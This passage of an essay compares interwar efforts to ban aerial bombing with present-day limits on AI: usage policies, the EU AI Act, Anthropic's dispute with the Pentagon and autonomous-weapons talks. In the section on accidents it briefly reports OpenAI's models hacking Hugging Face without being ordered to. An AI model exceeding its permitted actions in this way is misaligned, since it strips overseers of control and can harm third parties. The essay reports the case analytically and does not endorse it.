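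A cable in the Gisborne Times' *War from Air* (1933) reported that the exception for remote regions "produced a storm" when the General Commission discussed the clause in late May. Some delegates remarked sarcastically that Britain meant to reserve bombing for people inside a country's own frontiers, and asked why remote regions should enjoy this fruit of civilisation when those nearer the capital could not. Another speaker described what China had suffered from foreign raids. Hugh Wilson, for the United States, wanted an absolute and universal ban. He argued that people increasingly thought of bombing as a crime and that any exception would weaken that conviction.

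Eden replied that the alternative was to send large numbers of troops, which would cause more casualties. He said the RAF usually warned a tribe before a raid, and the warning alone was often enough. Britain was willing to name the regions where the exception would apply, and he added that its proposed figures would cut air forces by half.

His offer would have confined the exception to places outside Europe, so people in London or Berlin would have lost no legal protection. But it would have let bombing continue as a profession, because police bombing needs aircraft, stocks of bombs, trained crews and a staff to plan raids. The RAF flew the Hawker Hart both from English airfields and on the Indian frontier, and crews able to hit a village could also have hit a suburb. A store of bombs would have been evidence of bad faith under a complete ban, but the exception would have let Britain explain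 any store as police equipment.

Other empires could have claimed the same right. France had bombed rebels in Syria, and Spain and Italy had done so in North Africa. Japan described much of its campaign in Manchuria as suppressing bandits. If each government had exempted its own outlying regions, the treaty would have protected mostly people whose governments could retaliate from the air.

The exception also suited officials who did not want any ban. Lord Londonderry, then air secretary, told the House of Lords in 1935 that he had had the utmost difficulty preserving the use of the bomber, even on the frontiers of the Middle East and India.

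### Restraint and its collapse after 1939

In September 1937 the League condemned Japan's bombing of Chinese towns, but Japan continued. A year later the League's Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted three principles that Britain had proposed. According to Hansard (1939), they made it illegal to bomb civilians intentionally, limited targets to identifiable military objectives, and required care in attacking them. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* doubted that such rules, even if every nation signed them, would make anyone consider "a single gas-mask or dug-out" superfluous.

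When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. The RAF spent the first months attacking ships and dropping leaflets on German cities. Germany bombed Warsaw that September and Rotterdam in May 1940. The day after Rotterdam, the British Cabinet allowed raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr, and by September German bombers were attacking London nightly.

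Bombing then proved too inaccurate to preserve what was left of the distinction between factories and homes. A 1941 British study found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. By 1945 Allied bombing had killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and American incendiaries had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night.

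Everybody could see these breaches. The only available punishment was to bomb the other side's cities, and both air forces had the means ready.

### Usage policies for AI models

AI developers already rely heavily on bans on particular uses. Their usage policies forbid customers from using a model to design weapons or break into networks, for example. Such a policy leaves other customers free to use the whole model, and it can allow one use of an ability while forbidding another, such as finding software flaws to repair them but not to exploit them.

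A developer can close the account of a customer it catches breaking its usage policy, but it can also change the policy whenever it likes. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its policy's general ban on military uses but continued to forbid customers to develop weapons with its models. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

Enforcement is far weaker for open-weight models. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet in 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on one. Meta objected that they had no permission, but it could not take the model back. It would probably not have known about the chatbot if the researchers had not published a paper. In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its ban because, like Britain in 1933, it thought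 the banned use was acceptable for certain users.

### Bans on particular applications

A law can do more than a company's policy because a regulator can fine people who break it. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned several uses of AI, whatever model they involve. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

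Workers can complain about a camera used to infer their mood, and a regulator can demand the supplier's documents. The Hague jurists, by contrast, promised bombed civilians compensation but gave them nowhere to claim it.

The Act has a police exception too. It generally bans police from using live face recognition in public places, but member states may allow it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use first. This exception is tighter than Britain's, which would have let the government doing the bombing decide when to bomb. But a police force that uses the exception will still have the cameras and software, so a later government could widen the searches without buying new equipment.

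None of this restrains armies, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US defence department used its Claude models. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

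The talks failed in February, and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. That deal gave the department another supplier, whatever limits it contained.

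Anthropic sued in March, and because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts heard the case. They disagreed:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company |
| 25 September 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Two judges to one upheld the other designation as reasonable |

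*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company more widely. At the appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

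For now, the department has punished Anthropic for proposing the limits. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company could not have absorbed that loss, and other suppliers may avoid such disputes or keep them private. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. The public would then learn less about which uses suppliers had tried to rule out.

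One reasonable objection to letting companies set these limits is that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. Anthropic replied partly on technical grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. But even a supplier that wins a promise to respect its limits can do little to check that the promise is kept. The department runs its own operations and has good reasons to keep them secret, so the supplier would depend largely on what the department chose to reveal.

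### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The *Rolling text* (2025) by the treaty's group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) contains a draft definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

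The treaty's 128 parties then met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they did not agree to do so. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that the laws of war already covered these weapons. On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

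The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Most governments probably agreed with the ICRC, since the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

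Compliance with a binding treaty would be hard to check. The same drone can attack by itself or wait for an operator to approve each target, and the difference may be one setting in its software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a Cold War problem. Two Soviet missiles looked alike from outside, but only one was banned, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no similar measurement for AI.

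Requiring a person to approve each attack may also change less than it seems. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) discusses an American missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. A Military Times investigation blamed out-of-date data in an AI targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. People were in charge of the attack, but they relied on the system. Foreign observers could see the ruins but would have struggled to tell whether anyone had exercised real control.

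### Bans that have held

Poison gas is the best evidence that banning a use can work. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but let governments keep it, and many reserved the right to retaliate with it. Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks in the Second World War, but none used gas on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation mattered at least as much as the law. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

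Readiness can therefore support a ban as well as threaten it. It supported the ban on gas because a victim would know at once that an enemy had used it, and armies did not expect gas to win the war. Bombing was just as visible, but air forces thought it might win the war. AI attacks on computer networks are harder to detect than gas or bombing, and a victim may need weeks to work out who was responsible.

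| Forbidden use | Who can see a breach | Who can punish it | What stays ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing civilians | Everyone, though the attacker can deny the intention | The victim, by retaliating | Bombers, crews and bombs |
| Poison gas | The victim | The victim, if it has gas | Gas stocks |
| Misuse of a closed model | The developer, if it can watch the traffic | The developer, by closing the account | The model |
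| Misuse of an open-weight model | Usually only the user | Courts, if they can reach the user | Every downloaded copy |
| Practices banned by the EU | The people affected, and regulators | Regulators, through fines | Often the cameras and software |
| Uses excluded by a military contract | The armed forces, and perhaps the supplier | The supplier, by ending the contract | The model, or a rival's |
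| Autonomous attack, if governments ban it | The armed forces that used it | Still to be negotiated | The weapon |

Bans on use are strongest inside a country, where the people affected can complain and a court can order a company to pay. They also put little burden on honest users. A law that forbids employers to monitor emotions doesn't affect a hospital that reads scans with AI, but a limit on chips or model size could.

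A ban between governments can do some good even without inspectors. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They recommend the route that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A group of states frustrated by the consensus rule left the same Geneva forum, set themselves a deadline and allowed voting. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions, but Wan and colleagues think that using them now damages a state's reputation.

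That convention bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them. Governments took the same step with gas in 1993, when they agreed to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. They could do this without closing the chemical industry because a filled gas shell has no civilian purpose. Governments could ban autonomous weapons in the same way, since they can scrap a missile without harming anyone's business. A general-purpose model would be harder to scrap because businesses use it too.

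## Why the talks failed, and how far the comparison with AI holds

The Disarmament Conference discussed most of these methods but produced no treaty on aircraft. Governments that want to limit AI should expect similar trouble if the conference failed because nobody could separate airliners from bombers. The lesson for AI is much weaker if it failed because France and Germany quarrelled, or because Hitler wanted to rearm. Historians have argued for each of these explanations, and some put more blame on Britain and the United States.

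### How much the airliners mattered

The talks failed partly because governments saw little point in limiting air forces if converted airliners could replace them, according to Airminded's review *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005). The book under review, by the historian Uri Bialer, examines the fear of air attack among British ministers and officials. Holman likewise writes that abolishing military aircraft could not guarantee security by itself. He cites Phillip Meilinger's article on the RAF at Geneva to show that the talks had to cover civil aircraft too.

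British records show that the worry was genuine but also convenient. Scovill, in *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, a thesis based on government papers, found that RAF leaders objected to abolition because they feared it would strengthen countries with larger airlines than Britain's. They also objected to the obvious remedy, an international airline, because they feared France would have too much influence over it.

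France had mixed motives too. In January 1932 Louis Aubert, who helped devise the French plan, wrote in a private note that its central idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal", except as a tactic for winning over public opinion. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, found the note in the French archives. It suggests some French officials never expected governments to adopt the plan, though Aubert was not writing about airliners in particular.

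MacDonald's draft would also have limited new mobile guns to a calibre of about four inches and tanks to 16 tons. Governments failed to agree on these limits too, even though heavy guns and tanks had no civilian counterpart that an army could quickly convert. Convertible airliners therefore cannot explain why the whole conference failed, though they may explain part of the failure on aircraft.

### France, Germany and the English-speaking powers

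In 1919 France gave up its demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently, and in return Britain and the United States promised to defend France against Germany. The US Senate rejected the arrangement in March 1920, and Britain then dropped its promise too. When France refused in 1931 to disarm without new guarantees, it had already lost these earlier ones and had intelligence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles, including by training pilots in the Soviet Union.

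Germany wanted the same rights as its neighbours. In April 1932 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning proposed doubling the German army to 200,000 men and keeping the ban on its heaviest weapons if other countries accepted the same ban. British and American leaders thought this could be a basis for agreement. The French prime minister, André Tardieu, stayed away from the meeting, saying he had laryngitis, and Brüning lost office a month later. British writers at the time, including A.C. Temperley, an army officer who was at Geneva, blamed France for missed chances like this one.

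Later historians have been kinder to France. Maurice Vaïsse defends its caution as reasonable for a country that Germany had invaded twice since 1870. Dick Richardson and Carolyn Kitching put much more of the blame on Britain, arguing that the British Cabinet doomed the conference before it opened by deciding in December 1931 to offer no new security guarantees in Europe. Foreign Office officials described MacDonald's draft as "simply a demonstration for internal consumption". President Herbert Hoover expected the United States to play an inactive role because the US Navy was already under treaty limits and the US Army was small.

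Davies goes further than Vaïsse and argues that France conceded more than any other great power. In November 1932 it stopped asking Britain and the United States for military guarantees and asked only that they consult in a crisis. In June 1933 it accepted most of MacDonald's draft, provided that inspectors could first test the system of supervision for four years. Britain and the United States agreed to the trial period in September, and Germany left the conference on 14 October.

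These concessions should have produced an agreement if French demands for security had been the only obstacle, though Davies accepts that they may have come too late. After Brüning fell, Germany was unlikely to sign anything that delayed its rearmament. An earlier French concession might have worked.

Britain's exception for police bombing is less likely to have been the main cause. Critics later said that the air minister, Lord Londonderry, had wrecked the ban on bombing by insisting on the exception, but Scovill found that the Government of India, much of the Cabinet and most of the Dominions backed him. The clause banning bombing passed its first reading in May 1933 with the exception included, according to the press cable *To Abolish Bombing*. The exception angered other delegates but did not end the talks.

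Governments can act in their national interest without being cynical. In *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, Gray describes the claim that selfish governments prevented any restraint on bombing as a "standard refrain". He argues instead that the 1923 Hague rules failed because governments did not want to restrict a promising weapon they had hardly tested. The same uncertainty about bombers probably made air ministries cautious in 1932.

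### Germany's departure

The dates suggest that Hitler was not the original cause of the talks' failure. The Air Commission failed to agree on a test for dangerous aircraft in June 1932, seven months before he took office. Its last meeting was in March 1933, seven months before Germany left the conference. Germany had already walked out once, in July 1932 under Franz von Papen, and returned only after the other powers recognised its claim to equality that December.

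Hitler's policy helps explain why the talks never recovered. In June 1935 an MP asked Anthony Eden whether the conference should meet again to discuss abolishing air forces and internationalising airlines. Eden replied that this would serve no useful purpose until all the principal powers could take part (Hansard, 1935).

Britain also tried to negotiate a separate air pact with Germany, France and others, which would have accepted a German air force and tried to limit its growth. The pact did not depend on telling airliners from bombers, but it also failed. According to Airminded, Germany cared little about having its air force recognised as legitimate, and France was more interested in British guarantees. So even a perfect way to tell bombers from airliners would probably not have produced a lasting treaty after 1933.

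The technical problem matters most for 1932, when Germany still had a government that might have signed an agreement but the experts had no workable line to offer. Governments that trusted each other might have accepted a rough line and corrected it later, as they did with warships, but France and Germany did not trust each other.

### Warships and armed merchant ships

Navies faced a version of the airliner problem and still reached agreement. A shipyard could put guns on a passenger liner, as both Britain and Germany had done in the First World War. The Washington treaty of 1922 therefore banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for strengthening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches. Article 19 of the League of Nations draft of 1930 repeated this rule almost word for word, so the draft allowed merchant ships some preparation for military use, which Article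 28 prohibited for airliners.

The rule was good enough for ships because an armed liner could not replace a battleship. Armour made up roughly a third of a battleship's weight, and nobody could add that much to a finished liner. In November 1940 the British liner *Jervis Bay*, which carried old six-inch guns, met the German warship *Admiral Scheer*, which had six 11-inch guns. The *Scheer* put the liner out of action in under half an hour. The liner's captain attacked to give his convoy time to scatter, and most of the convoy escaped, but no admiralty would have counted armed liners in its battle fleet.

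The 1930 draft could also list the features that made a ship a fighting ship. A naval supply ship or troop transport was exempt from the limits only if it had no armour, torpedo tubes, heavy guns or minelaying equipment, had a designed speed of at most 20 knots, and met further conditions on smaller guns and aircraft. Delegates had no comparable list for aeroplanes, and in the votes on thresholds they had split over whether weight alone was enough.

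Two other rules suited ships better than aircraft. Article 17 banned governments from acquiring oversized warships or allowing anyone to build them on their territory, for any customer. Had it covered aircraft, it would have closed the route that Junkers took through Sweden. Navies also could not replace most new battleships until they were 20 years old, whereas few air forces of the time kept a bomber in front-line service for even 10 years.

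Conversion still weakened the naval limits where a warship's hull resembled an ordinary ship's. In 1934 and 1935 Japan began building two naval support ships designed for later conversion into aircraft carriers, and both became carriers during 1940 and 1941. The limits worked best on battleships, because nobody could add their most important features to a finished ship.

The Washington limits on battleships held until the end of 1936, when they expired because Japan had given notice two years earlier. Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, much as Germany wanted equality with France. Battleships were still easy to recognise, which had made the treaty workable, but this did not keep Japan in it.

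### The 1990 treaty on conventional forces

Fifty-six years after Geneva, governments did limit combat aircraft. NATO's 16 members and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It covered the land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains and set the same limits for each alliance:

| Weapon | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
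|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The treaty defined a combat aircraft by its weapons and equipment, and an accompanying list named the existing types, such as the F-16 and the MiG-29. In 1932 the Air Commission had said that nobody could designate bombers by name. By 1990 air forces could name them because strike aircraft had weapon mountings, military radar and ejection seats, and looked nothing like airliners.

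Some hard cases remained. The Soviet Union wanted to leave out trainers and air-defence fighters. The negotiators included the fighters, excluded basic trainers, and let each alliance disarm up to 550 of its more advanced trainers and stop counting them towards its limit. Land-based naval aircraft had a separate limit of 430 for each alliance.

Countries exchanged detailed lists of their forces and then admitted foreign inspectors to check the lists. An inspection team gave at least 36 hours' notice of its arrival and named the first site only after it had landed. A government could not refuse a visit to a declared site. During the first 120 days, it had to accept inspections of up to a fifth of its declared units and sites. Inspectors could generally enter any building with a door more than two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through a smaller one. They did not need to visit airlines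 or civil aircraft factories, so the inspections put few commercial secrets at risk.

An air force could still turn a transport into a bomber. In February 1991 American crews dropped 15,000-pound bombs on Iraqi positions from the rear doors of Hercules transports, but only because the Americans and their allies already controlled the sky. A slow transport would have had little chance of surviving over Germany in 1990, when both sides had thousands of fighters and missiles. Better defences had made conversion much less valuable, and this helped the treaty as much as the difference in appearance between transports and bombers did.

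The politics had changed as well. Tanks had been just as easy to recognise between 1973 and 1989, when the two alliances held talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe and failed to agree. They agreed quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut Soviet military spending. Before the signing, the Soviet army still moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. By November 1995 the parties had eliminated more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

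### What the comparisons imply

Setting the cases side by side helps to separate technology from politics.

| Talks | Easy to tell from civilian equipment? | Political setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, Washington, 1921–22 | Yes | Five powers wanted to save money | Limits held until 1936 |
| Aircraft, Washington, 1921–22 | No | The same five powers | No limit |
| Cruisers, Geneva, 1927 | Yes | Britain and the United States disagreed | No limit until 1930 |
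| Tanks and heavy guns, Geneva, 1932–34 | Yes | France and Germany disagreed | No limit |
| Bombers, Geneva, 1932–34 | No | France and Germany disagreed | No limit |
| Forces in central Europe, Vienna, 1973–89 | Yes | Cold War rivalry | No limit |
| Combat aircraft, Europe, 1990 | Yes | The Cold War was ending | Limits, until Russia left |

The talks succeeded only when the weapon was easy to recognise and the main powers wanted a deal. Politics alone could clearly stop an agreement, as the cruisers, tanks and Vienna talks show. The evidence that technology could also stop one is weaker because it comes mainly from the aircraft talks at Washington, where the same governments that limited battleships failed to limit aeroplanes. Their experts blamed the ease of converting civil aircraft, but Gray's explanation may also apply, since air forces in 1921 were only beginning to learn what bombers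 could do.

A political setting is also easy to call favourable after talks have succeeded. The naval powers of 1921 distrusted each other, and Japan accepted fewer battleships only reluctantly. If those talks had collapsed, historians could easily have found political reasons for the failure.

### The knock-out blow that never came

Governments at Geneva were bargaining over a danger they had badly misjudged. Holman's *The Next War in the Air* calls the feared knock-out blow from the air "a myth with consequences". In 1937 British planners estimated that 60 days of German bombing would kill 600,000 people, or 10,000 a day. The Blitz, the main German air attack on Britain, lasted about eight months in 1940 and 1941 and killed about 43,000, or fewer than 180 a day.

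People with opposite aims shared the myth. According to Airminded, pacifists and supporters of a larger air force used the same visions of London in ruins. In a privately organised ballot in Britain, about 10 million of 12 million votes favoured abolishing air forces, while 44 of 62 newspapers wanted an RAF as strong as any other air force. Bialer thought the British preoccupation with bombing went beyond rational reflection.

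Exaggerated fears of bombing made governments more eager for a treaty but less able to accept an imperfect one. If bombing could destroy a country in a few days, even 50 airliners left in service under a treaty might decide a war. If it killed hundreds of people a day while the country went on fighting, other governments could accept those 50 airliners and would have time to respond to cheating. A more accurate estimate of the damage might have made a partial limit on bombers acceptable.

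Radar then changed air defence. On 26 February 1935, less than two years after the Air Commission's last meeting, British scientists used reflected radio waves to detect a bomber about eight miles away. By 1939 a chain of coastal stations could detect high-flying aircraft about 160 kilometres away. A bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour took 32 minutes to cover that distance, and a Spitfire needed less than ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. At least in daylight, radar operators could now direct fighters to the enemy, so the fighters did not have to search the sky as Baldwin had assumed.

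People who feared bombers between the wars were more wrong about how quickly bombing would win a war than about how much suffering it would eventually cause, and by 1945 the atomic bomb existed. A treaty in 1932 would have addressed a danger that was still some years away.

Negotiators on AI face a similar problem, because it is easier to find out what a model can do than how much damage it would cause. In 1932 experts knew roughly what a bomber could carry but guessed at what a tonne of bombs would do to a city's morale. Testers now know that a model can break into a browser, but nobody knows how much harm a state could do with thousands of such attacks. Judgements of ability can also go out of date within about a year, as OpenAI's findings on hacking with open-weight models did, and defences may improve unexpectedly.

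### Desirability and feasibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties on land mines. They concluded that success depends on whether a limit is desirable and feasible. Its desirability depends on how horrible or destabilising governments consider the weapon, weighed against its military value. Its feasibility depends on four things: a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, the ability to obey it, the ability to check that others do, and a small number of countries whose agreement matters.

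The table applies these tests to three cases. The judgements follow from the evidence above and are rough.

| Test | Battleships, 1922 | Bombers, 1932 | Advanced AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, but very expensive | Thought to be decisive | High and rising |
| Horror or instability | A costly arms race | Extreme | Serious, but disputed |
| Clear line | Tonnage and gun size | None agreed | Compute, as a rough filter |
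| Ability to obey | Good | Poor in war | Good for large training runs, poor for copies |
| Ability to check | Good | Poor | Poor, except for very large data centres |
| Countries that matter | Five | At least seven | Two for the largest models, many for misuse |

Limits on bombers did badly on every part of feasibility. Even governments that tried to restrain their bombing found it hard to do so. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) describes how German crews went off course in August 1940 and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A rule that a lost navigator can break by accident is fragile, and so would be a rule that an AI agent can break without anyone ordering it to.

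One weakness of the account is that military value is hard to know in advance. Scharre and Lamberth consider it the most important influence on desirability, and two lawyers whose lists they discuss, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, also put a weapon's effectiveness first. But governments act on the value they expect. In 1932 they overestimated bombers and were reluctant to give them up. They had banned the use of poison gas in 1925, when they expected less of it.

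Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is unworkable. They compare it to trying to ban industrialisation in the 19th century, when governments instead restricted particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. They think governments could still prohibit some uses of AI. One precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which covers lasers designed to blind people and sets no limit on a laser's power. A ban based on purpose needs no threshold, but an inspector would find an AI model's purpose much harder to identify than a laser's.

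### Where AI differs from aircraft

AI is harder to control because models are easy to copy. A country that wanted a thousand more bombers needed factories, metal and several years. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits a second can copy it in about 11 minutes. Limits on who may possess a model therefore depend on preventing the first leak. Copies still need chips to run on, so limits on hardware remain partly effective.

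The small number of chipmakers makes AI easier to limit than bombers in this respect. Many countries could build aeroplanes in 1932, but the few governments that control advanced chipmaking could enforce a limit without the consent of 60 others. This advantage may shrink as China develops its own chips, and it doesn't help control models that already run on ordinary hardware.

AI also changes faster than bombers did. Bombers took about 14 years to double in speed. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls sixfold a year, it halves about every four and a half months. Any agreement on AI would therefore need to give someone the power to change its numerical limits without a new conference.

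Private companies lead the development of AI, which makes limits harder to impose in some ways and easier in others. Airlines in the 1930s relied heavily on subsidies, and air forces were among the aircraft makers' most important customers, so governments had strong influence over both. AI companies have their own money and customers, know more about their models than most officials do, and can lobby against limits or move work abroad. But many armed forces have only begun to rely on AI, whereas by 1932 the RAF had already built its plans, and its case for independence, around the bomber. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments can sometimes ban a weapon more easily before their forces depend on it.

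Criminals and terrorists can use AI, whereas no private group in 1932 had an air fleet. A treaty between governments does not bind such groups, and checking on millions of users is harder than counting squadrons. Aircraft became a partial parallel on 11 September 2001, when nineteen hijackers used four unmodified airliners as weapons and killed nearly 3,000 people. A limit on air forces would not have prevented the attacks, and governments responded by locking cockpit doors and searching passengers. But the shared threat can also bring rivals together, because Washington and Beijing both lose if a criminal gang can shut down hospitals or banks.

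The risk of accidents is the difference between AI and bombers that most favours agreement. Bombers rarely endangered the country that owned them. An AI system may do something that nobody ordered, as when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and a more capable one might do serious damage at home. A government could therefore have reason to limit its own systems even if its rival did not.

How much this helps depends on how much harm governments expect accidents to do to them. Suppose a new system would give its owner a military advantage worth 10 units, and the government building it expects accidents to do it 4 units of harm. It will still build the system, even if accidents would do another 20 units of harm to other countries. If it expects 12 units of harm to itself, it has a reason to stop even without a treaty. Between these cases, where the advantage exists mainly because a rival might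 build the system first, an agreement could leave both sides better off. But officials who doubt the danger of accidents will see only another arms race.

### Reasoning from one case

A sceptic can object that one failed conference proves very little. The talks faced the world depression, Japan's invasion of Manchuria, Hitler's rise and the similarity of airliners to bombers all at once, and nobody can be sure from a single outcome which of these mattered. People can also pick the precedent that suits their expectations, with those who expect AI treaties to fail citing Geneva and those who are more hopeful citing the 1990 treaty.

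The writer Peter W. Singer noted that the United States had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare for a quarter of a century, then adopted it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He suggested that promises about autonomous weapons might be abandoned in the same way. ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay on the First World War, rejects the idea that such restraints always collapse. In 1914 German pilots were under written orders to fire incendiary bullets only at observation balloons, because an earlier declaration had banned using the bullets against people. British and French pilots wanted similar orders because they feared execution if captured with the bullets.

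The bomber case is best used to study how limits can fail, without predicting whether limits on AI will. The Hawker Fury and the Hawker Hart would have had similar weights but very different loads even if Hitler had never taken power. This is a good reason to ask whether a single measure could also mislead regulators about AI models, which investigators can check directly, as Kaplan did.

Comparisons within the period also help because they hold some causes steady while others vary, but larger collections of cases help more. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James D. Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that armies mostly obeyed the laws of war when their enemies did, and that one-sided restraint was rare. The bombing of 1940 fits that pattern, so the collapse of restraint over London was not unique to aircraft. No comparable collection exists for treaties on general-purpose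 software, and the history of aircraft is no basis for estimating how likely such a treaty is to succeed.
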